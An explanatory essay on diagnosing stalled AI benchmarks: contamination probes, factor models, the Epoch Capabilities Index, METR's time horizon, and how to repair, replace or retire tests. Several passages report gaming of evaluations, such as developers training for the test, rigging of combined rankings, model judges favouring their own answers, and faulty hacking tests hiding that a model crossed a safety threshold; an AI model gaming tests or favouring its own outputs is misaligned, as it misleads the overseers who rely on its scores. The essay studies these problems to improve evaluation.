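*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate GSM8K. The team matched GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. A second person solved each draft problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This left 1,419 of 2,108 drafts. When people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes.

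Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size. Leading models scored about the same on both sets. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorised problems had inflated its score but didn't account for most of it.

An evaluator should test several models on the new items, because a drop in every model's score may only mean that the new items are harder. If only some models' scores drop, that suggests those models had memorised the original items. If the older models' scores drop most, their original scores were inflated and made later progress look smaller than it was.

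### Probes for memorised items

If some models' scores drop more than others, a probe can help explain why. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes one in which researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to supply it. Even a model that can work out the right answer is unlikely to reproduce the exact wrong option unless it has seen the question. Some commercial models could reproduce it.

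Another check measures how likely a model is to generate the test items. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to generate GSM8K problems tended to have larger score drops on the new problems. But the squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so other factors caused much of the difference between models. Evaluators can also reword the items or change their numbers and see whether scores fall.

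Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, who found the label errors in ImageNet, suggest keeping the corrected labels of some faulty items secret. A model that keeps giving the old wrong labels is probably overfitted to the test.

A positive result from a contamination test is good evidence that a model has seen an item, though not that it used the memory to answer. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen it. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, found no detection method that was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Siddeeq and colleagues compared their tasks with two older benchmarks and found no close match in wording, but they note that this cannot show whether the tasks were in a model's training data.

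### What a real limit looks like

A failure probably reflects a real limit of the model if the item is sound, the model fails it repeatedly in different set-ups, and it also fails new items of the same kind. Such failures can remain even on benchmarks that researchers consider saturated. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the study behind GSM8K-Platinum, relabelled parts of fifteen of these benchmarks. Models still failed some of the cleaned questions, so label errors did not explain all their remaining mistakes.

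In the invented audit, suppose the model solves 5 of the 12 sound items once it has more time or another scaffold, and fails each of the other 7 in ten further attempts. The model might still be able to solve any one of those 7 one time in five, since it would then fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. But 70 failures in 70 attempts suggest that its average chance of success across the 7 items is below about 4%. Epoch AI's repeated runs on FrontierMath had the same purpose.

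Scaled up to all 90 unsolved items, these results suggest that about 54 are faulty, that the model failed about 15 because of the running conditions, and that it cannot reliably solve about 21. The last figure is rough, with a 95% interval of 11 to 37.

The evaluator can then look for what the seven items have in common. If they all require reading values from a chart, the evaluator can write 50 new chart-reading items. If the model fails most of the new items, it is probably weak at reading charts, and better answer keys or longer time limits will not help. If it solves most of them, something else is unusual about the original seven, and the reviewers should look at those again.

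## Comparing a stalled test with other measures of progress

An evaluator can audit a benchmark's items and runs to look for the reason its score has stalled. They can also check whether other measures of the same ability have kept rising. This second method works even when the benchmark is private and outsiders can't inspect its items.

### Three kinds of outside evidence

Psychologists use three terms to describe how a test compares with outside evidence. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct. It has *discriminant validity* if its scores agree less well with those of tests of different constructs. It has *criterion validity* if its scores track an outcome that matters outside testing (the criterion), such as whether clients accept a model's work.

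*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, illustrates the first two with mathematics. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should usually score above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on geography trivia, the correlation between the two math tests is no evidence of a separate mathematical skill.

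Suppose a coding benchmark has stalled. The evaluator can look at other coding tests and at tests of other skills.

| Other coding tests | Tests of other skills | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The stalled test is faulty, too narrow or out of range |
| Flat | Rising | Coding skill has stalled, or the coding tests share a fault |
| Flat | Flat | Models have stalled generally, or all the tests are near their limits |

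Tests built the same way are a poor check on each other. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both had overly strict hidden tests, so that shared fault could have caused a stall on both. Reviews by a project's maintainers would be a better check, because maintainers don't judge code by hidden tests.

A test can also correlate well with other tests after it has stopped distinguishing the best models. Suppose ten old models score between 20% and 90% on a test and five new ones all score 98%. Across all fifteen models, the scores may still correlate well with those on other tests, but they can't be used to rank the new five.

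### What several tests share

Factor models put these ideas into an equation. In the simplest version, each test score has three parts:

score = (loading × shared ability) + test-specific part + error

The shared ability is whatever makes a model do well on all the tests in the group, and the loading is how strongly one test's score depends on it. The test-specific part covers anything that helps a model only on this test, such as familiarity with an unusual answer format or memorised items. The error is chance variation, which would differ on a rerun.

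If two tests are related only through a shared ability, and scores and ability are standardized, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings on that ability. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of each loading is the proportion of variance in that test's scores that the ability accounts for, which is 81% for the first test and 64% for the second.

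When a score stalls, an evaluator can use the equation to compare the expected gain with the observed one. Suppose a benchmark's score used to rise eight points for each unit of shared ability. Other tests suggest that the newest models are one unit better, but the benchmark's score has risen only one point. Repeated runs can show how much of the missing seven points is error. The rest must come from a lower loading, as happens near a ceiling, or from the test-specific part, as when an older model had memorised solutions that its successor hasn't. The equation doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the evaluator still has to read the items.

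Kearns fitted factor models to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles in logic, language and common sense. Scores on most of the tasks correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for model size, since the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) explained about 47% of the differences between models on it. Earlier researchers had interpreted similar factors as general ability.

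Two AI benchmarks can correlate simply because large models do better at nearly everything. Psychologists' methods do not correct for model size, because human test takers have no equivalent of parameter count. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Agreement between two tests is therefore better evidence of a common skill when it holds among models of similar size.

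Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which allows size to influence the abilities and fits scores with curves that flatten near the top and bottom rather than with straight lines. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns credits this to including size. But a version with the curves and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curves seem to account for most of the change, and an evaluator who ignores floors and ceilings may mistake several skills for one.

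The thesis gives good reason to distrust raw correlations but only weak evidence for the model it proposes instead. To test the model's predictions, Kearns held out each task in turn, fitted the lowest 80% of its scores and predicted the highest 20%. The model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that also estimates abilities from benchmark scores and 3.56 for size alone. The difference from the rival is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

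### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a more practical approach and combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 of them. The index uses the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, or discrimination. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the scores alone, according to its *Methodology*. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

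Testing the same models on several benchmarks lets us compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 73.1% on the first and 4.7% on the second. On this curve, 73.1% puts the model 5 points above the first benchmark's difficulty, and 4.7% puts it 15 points below the second's, so the second is 20 points harder. The next table adds an older, easier benchmark and shows the expected scores of three invented models.

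| Benchmark | Difficulty | Model at 150 | Model at 160 | Model at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 125 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Middle | 145 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| New | 165 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Each model is ten points better than the one before. Scores on the old benchmark stay flat throughout, and in the second step they rise only four points on the middle benchmark but 46 on the new one. The index can keep rising as long as someone adds harder benchmarks before models saturate the existing ones. Without them, the strongest models would eventually be left out, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

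Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. At 14 points a year, the leading model would go from 5% to 95% in about two years on the first version of ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The same rise would take more than five years on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. The two-year figure fits Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Two benchmarks can therefore saturate at very different times even when the same models are tested on both.

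Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score a week later.

These numbers can change even when the models don't. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Epoch AI had Fable 5.1 at 166, and the November newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169. Epoch AI updates its data periodically, which presumably explains the shifts. Three points equal about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, so a comparison over time should use values from a single edition of the index.

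The index is also too noisy to reveal a stall of a few months. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the record had risen by only 0.3 points when GPT-5 Pro came out in October. Six weeks later, Gemini 3 Pro raised it by another 2.8 points. The 90% intervals for GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were each nearly four points wide.

The index ranks models from Google DeepMind, which funded the paper behind the index. Some Google DeepMind researchers also helped write the paper. Epoch AI publishes the index's code and says the index is its own independent product.

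### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success declines with task length. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 0.8, the model solves about 80% of 42-minute tasks, 75% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person four hours.

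The time horizon formula is the ECI curve with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. But METR gets its difficulties by timing people, so they don't depend on the models being tested, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores of the models it wants to rank.

The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months on average. METR estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, but the two figures need not match exactly because METR changed the tasks along the way.

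The time horizon also has a ceiling problem, because a 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working days. With too few long tasks, the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data. Suppose a test has only six-minute and eight-hour tasks, and a model solves 90% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones. Its estimated horizon is about 22 hours, far longer than any task in the test. If a successor solves 99% of the short tasks and still 60% of the long ones, the estimate falls to about 12 hours. The successor is better, but its higher score on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

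METR's *Notes* lists two pieces from early 2026 on these limits. Thomas Kwa responded to misreadings of the time horizon, and Alexander Barry examined how the choice of statistical model affects the estimates.

### The plateau of 2024

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A year later, Anthropic reported 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. In April 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argued in a blog post that converging scores like these were evidence of diminishing returns. Epoch AI later estimated how the best ECI score changed before and after the post.

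| Date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |

Marcus was right that the leading models had hardly improved for a year. The index rose by 1.4 points in 13 months, well within its margin of error. But his argument failed as a forecast almost at once, because the best score rose by 15 points in the next eight months, about ten times the gain of the previous 13 months.

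MMLU could have shown little of this rise. About 6.5% of its questions have faults, so scores had room for only seven to ten more points of real improvement. Other measures would not have helped much in April 2024 either, because the ECI did not exist yet and models were also scoring poorly on ARC-AGI, where they had plenty of room to improve. Such measures can show whether progress has slowed, but not how long the slowdown will last.

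Progress also sped up after Marcus's post among models without extended reasoning, with scores rising from 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 ten months later. Marcus could still be defended on the grounds that the jump came from a new method and that returns to the old one were diminishing. The slower trend of 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning gives this some support.

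Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted the following months. On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

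Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the scores best. Scores kept rising at a steady rate rather than stalling. One possible reason for the lack of acceleration is that WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not recently trained models for those conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, too little to detect a modest break in the trend.

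### Do the distances mean anything?

The finding of an acceleration depends on distances between scores, which are harder to justify than rankings. If benchmark curves share the same S shape and differ only in difficulty and slope, a ten-point gap means the same near the bottom of the ECI as near the top. But nothing guarantees this shared shape, and without it the scores may show only which models are better. Stretching parts of the scale could then make a steady rise look like a sharp acceleration or a slowdown.

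How large an advance looks can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 on the ECI and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 155, a gain that usually takes about four months. METR estimated their time horizons at about five hours and twelve hours. That increase of about seven hours is larger than the gain from all earlier AI progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it is a little over one doubling.

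Someone who only wants to know whether a stalled benchmark has stopped tracking progress can largely avoid this problem. They only need to check whether newer models beat older ones on other sound tests by more than chance would explain. Someone claiming that progress has slowed or sped up also needs to know how large the gaps between models are.

Three measures showed a break at about the same time. Epoch AI would reply that this is unlikely if each scale is distorted in its own way, but the three are not independent. All of them rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and many of the harder benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards test multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. A change in the tests could therefore have produced some of the apparent change in the models. WeirdML's straight line also fits this explanation, because that index relies on a single benchmark.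 Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations looks for a single sudden break, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

Some measures of progress use units that are already meaningful, such as hours of work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The two models are 7.5 points apart on the ECI. A pilot with one task can't establish how much faster people work for each additional ECI point, but more experiments of this kind could.

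### Stalls in one skill and work that is hard to check

An overall capability score can also rise while one skill does not improve. Lee's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 is nearly an example.

| Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 164 | 166 |
| Software engineering | 167 | 164 |

GPT-6 Astra set a new record on the general index but scored three points lower on software engineering than the model it overtook, so a programmer would have seen no progress. The general record may be partly due to mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170.

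Epoch AI addresses this by publishing separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, but that works only for skills that enough benchmarks cover. If only two of the 41 benchmarks tested chart reading, models could stop improving at it while the other 39 kept the general index rising at nearly its usual rate.

Both the ECI and the time horizon also favour work that a computer can check. Epoch AI concedes that the acceleration it found may not extend to other work, because developers can train models most easily on tasks that can be marked automatically. METR reported in November that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence from people who judge finished work.

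One measure to compare with a stalled test is the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The center gave these models better scaffolds, so not all of the rise comes from the models.

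These results are a small test of the ECI's criterion validity. Fable 5 leads on both measures, with an ECI of 162.5. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the ECI (158.7 to 157.7) but lower on freelance work. That ECI difference is within the index's error, so the two measures do not clearly disagree, but three models are too few for them to strongly confirm each other.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% of the available marks. In an earlier attempt by an Epoch AI researcher, which used different tasks, AI failed every one. Hong found that, as of November, a model could still top the ECI without meeting Epoch AI's standard for employees.

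Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores improve more than models' ability to do useful work. Benchmark makers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, they tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train for the test. Tests of real work avoid some of these problems, and even the best models still have room to improve on them. But these tests take much more effort to run, and 11 tasks are too few to distinguish models of similar ability.

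## Repairing, replacing or retiring a test

Whether an evaluator should repair, replace or retire a test depends on why its score has stalled.

| Diagnosis | Action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys or faulty graders | Correct or remove the items | Expert time, and a break between old and new scores |
| Tight limits or an unsuitable scaffold | Change the setup | More computation, including reruns of older models |
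| Items too easy for the best models | Add harder items | New items have no track record |
| A sound test with too broad a name | Rename the claim | The narrower claim answers fewer people's questions |
| Widely memorised solutions | Retire the test for comparing leading models | The record of progress ends |
| A real limit of the models | Keep the test as it is | Only the cost of further runs |

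Renaming a test takes the least work. An evaluator can relabel a "software engineering" benchmark as "small bug fixes in Python projects" without writing new tasks or rerunning the test, and the old scores stay valid. Retiring a test is harder because one developer can't make others stop using it. Vals AI was still ranking models on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, seven months after OpenAI stopped using it.

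### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Suppose an older model scored 50% on a benchmark before its repair, and a new model scores 80% on the repaired version. A chart that joins the two scores shows a gain of 30 points. But if the older model would score 72% on the repaired version, 22 of those points come from the repair and eight from the new model.

When Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath in June 2026, it labelled the corrected problems version 2 and kept version 1 available. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI also added version 2 scores for some notable models it had already tested. Readers need such scores to tell how much of a change in results comes from the repair and how much from better models.

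If the evaluator has only corrected an answer key or removed an item, it can re-mark the stored answers without running the models again. If the wording of an item has changed, the models have to answer it again, and developers may have withdrawn the older models by then. The evaluator can still compare old and new models on the items that did not change. In FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, that would be 172 of the original 300 problems. The standard error of a score is about 31% larger with 172 problems than with 295.

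In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. The second score would let readers see whether the known faults change the comparison they care about.

A new test avoids the break in the record but starts without evidence that it is valid. Nobody knows yet how its scores relate to those on other tests, or how often its grader is wrong. OpenAI, for example, endorsed SWE-Bench Pro for less than five months.

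The new test may also be out of date by the time it is released. In a podcast by Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski described building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to recreate a program from its documentation and behaviour, without seeing the source code. Models were solving many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggested trying out a few hard tasks before building the rest. He also argued that a benchmark is worth having even if models saturate it on release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. That is a fair defence if the aim is to describe current models, but a benchmark that is already saturated doesn't help track future ones.

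### Can a flawed test still rank models?

Some faults may not be worth repairing. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not their scores. Accuracy seldom carries over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings often do. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The ranking had also hardly changed on the new ImageNet test images that Recht and colleagues collected.

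A flawed test can still rank models correctly when the fault affects them all about equally, as wrong answer keys often do. Contamination can affect models very differently. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 70%, and the weaker one has memorised the answers to 40% of the items it can't solve. The weaker model then scores 82% and ranks above the better one. Scaffolds can also change the order, as they did on CORE-Bench.

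Hardt accepts that language models weaken the argument, because they learn from huge collections of web text and some are better prepared for a given test than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", which includes legitimate practices such as adding question-and-answer examples to the training data. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, after adjusting for the computation used in training. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on similar questions, both gaps shrank to half a point.

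Memorised items probably don't explain those gaps. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had a similar lead only after the researchers rewrote the items as MMLU-style multiple-choice questions. The newer models had apparently become better at that kind of question. Much of their apparent progress for a given amount of computation therefore came from better preparation, and a ranking of old and new models would have been misleading even if every item had stayed secret.

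Equal practice also makes benchmarks agree more on how models rank. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without equal practice. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Equal practice raised the average tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, this means that a typical pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs without equal practice and 88% with it.

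These results are less reassuring about leading models. The largest model in the study had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and Kearns's thesis suggests that such differences can make unrelated tests agree. Ranking five top models of similar ability is much harder. Outsiders also can't retrain a commercial model unless its developer lets them, and the extra practice requires suitable questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that different sets of practice questions can give the same model substantially different scores on reasoning tests, and proposes a method that needs no training set.

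Leaderboards that combine many tasks have another weakness, which Hardt traces to voting theory. Adding a model can change the order of the models already ranked, even if they haven't changed. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models on five tasks and adds up each model's ranks, with the lowest total in the lead. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads with 7 to B's 8. Someone then adds a weaker model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but lands between B and A on the other two. A's total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8, so B now leads.

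The choice of items can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew 1,000-item tests from a large pool under four sampling rules. Changing the mix of items could reverse the order of two models even when the overall ranking stayed much the same. Developers can also exploit rankings that combine several datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how few of those datasets a developer would need to train on to move its model up to a chosen rank.

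A flawed test can still help a customer choose between two models if its flaws affect both about equally. An evaluator who has audited the items can check this by ranking the models again using only the sound items.

### Relaxing one of four requirements

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that the usual design for reasoning benchmarks no longer works. Tests such as GPQA used only text, had tasks that experts could finish in hours, were easy to mark, and asked for things that experts did better than models. For replacements, Epoch AI proposes dropping at least one of these four requirements. It says this would take more time and money, but dropping any of them also makes scores harder to interpret, each in a different way.

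| Requirement relaxed | Example | What the test gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching labelled furniture parts to the steps of a manual | Failures may reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning |
| Short tasks | Writing a C compiler as good as the standard ones | Runs cost more, so there are fewer items and larger errors |
| Easy marking | Analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article | Experts have to judge each new model's work, and may disagree |
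| Expert human superiority | Solving open problems in mathematics | Nobody knows the answers in advance, or whether every item has one |

Epoch AI's team made the furniture test during a staff outing by laying out the parts of an IKEA product and asking models which step each part first appeared in. The best models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make a useful test of this kind in a week, which is rarely true of the other three.

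### Open problems with machine-checked answers

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives up expert superiority but keeps easy marking. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

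This removes the need for an answer key, and a conjecture that turns out to be false is still a fair item because a model can disprove it. Epoch AI's earlier set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, asks instead for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. If no such object exists, nobody can solve the problem. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of the set, which would limit the highest achievable score to between 60% and 90%.

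When a benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem. The written proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. Scores on the benchmark may therefore understate mathematical ability by a wide margin.

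In the first run, five models had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Scores therefore started near zero, and the difference between two successes and none is too small to be significant. But Astra could solve its two problems reliably. Across all its attempts, including extra ones outside the official run, it solved one six times out of six and the other four out of four. The extra attempts, some with larger budgets, produced solutions to three more problems. The computation for all the attempts cost over $220,000.

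By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The total of 17 combines everyone's solutions, so it is not any one model's score.

Those published solutions will eventually enter training data. Epoch AI deals with this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. If it left out all 17, every model tested by that date would score zero on the remaining 51, which nobody had solved. Epoch AI could still compare future models fairly, but the record of progress would start again from zero.

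### Expert judges and sealed reserves

Other designs keep the tasks realistic and give up automatic marking. In OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI recommends using judges who already assess people's work. For example, the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'.

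First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, shows how much work expert grading takes. In October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade five systems on ten problems. They judged exposition and citation as well as correctness. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct, but the experts considered the citations adequate in only four of the ten. Running Astra on all ten problems cost $36. The experts' time presumably cost far more, and the project needs it again for every new system.

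First Proof uses new problems in each batch, which prevents models from memorising them but makes progress harder to measure. The best system solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch. That gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the new problems may have been easier.

Model judges tend to favour their own answers. Human verdicts can be used to correct this bias, but Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction method does no better than collecting twice as many human verdicts. Model judges would then save at most half of the experts' work.

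A sealed reserve lets test makers keep automatic marking and still guard against memorisation. Suppose they write 1,000 items, publish a random 500, and seal the rest until the best public score reaches 85%. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally difficult, which is hard to achieve with items written later. If a model scores 85% on the public half and 75% on the reserve, the gap is about four times its standard error and suggests memorisation. Setting the 85% threshold in advance stops the makers from opening the reserve at a moment that suits them.

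But half of the items provide no information until the makers open the reserve, and they can rely on it fully only once, because running a commercial model on the items reveals them to its developer. The reserve has the same range of difficulty and the same share of wrong answer keys as the public half, so it can expose memorised answers but can't raise the test's ceiling. The makers could seal harder items instead, but then a lower score on those wouldn't point to memorisation. Epoch AI did something similar when it kept 20 of FrontierMath's 48 private Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, though it tested models on them from the start.

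### Capability thresholds

A customer choosing between two models needs only a reliable ranking, but safety decisions often depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or hold a model back. A ranking doesn't show whether any model has reached that level, so Hardt's defence of rankings offers little help with these decisions.

When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it said that the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It worried that impossible tasks made models look less capable than they were. Screening out such tasks roughly doubled GPT-4o's best score, from 16% to 33.2%, so the model would have scored below a 25% threshold on the original version and above it on the new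 one. Developers usually weigh several tests, but tests built in the same way can share a fault.

Impossible tasks in a test of hacking could also hide that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model solves 70% of the test's 100 tasks, and its newest model solves 62. If an audit then finds that 20 of the 38 failures were on impossible tasks, the model solved 62 of the 80 possible ones, or 77.5%, so it had already crossed the threshold before the audit.

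Real hacking tests have mostly had a different problem: models reach the maximum score. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that leading models were outpacing hacking benchmarks. US agencies faced a deadline weeks later to set up a classified process for testing such models. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in that claim, but OpenAI's results point the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

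A score of 100% shows that a model has crossed every threshold the test can measure. It can't show whether the model has also crossed a higher one, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks, and a more dangerous successor would get the same score. ExploitGym, a similar test, can still measure improvement because Astra scored only 42.4% on it and Sol 30.3%.

Testing models on old software flaws can also inflate scores, because their training data may include descriptions of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Such a test must be replaced regularly, because later models will train on descriptions of those flaws too.

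An inflated score may lead a company to delay a model or add safeguards it doesn't need, while a score that is too low may lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards. When a decision depends on whether a model crosses a threshold, an evaluator should therefore report a high estimate of its ability alongside the usual score, for example by counting every disputed failure as a success. A larger budget can also raise the score. GPT-6 Astra solved two Erdős problems under the standard limits and five with more attempts and money. An attacker can try again and spend more too, so a limit chosen to compare models fairly may be too tight for judging what a model could help someone do.
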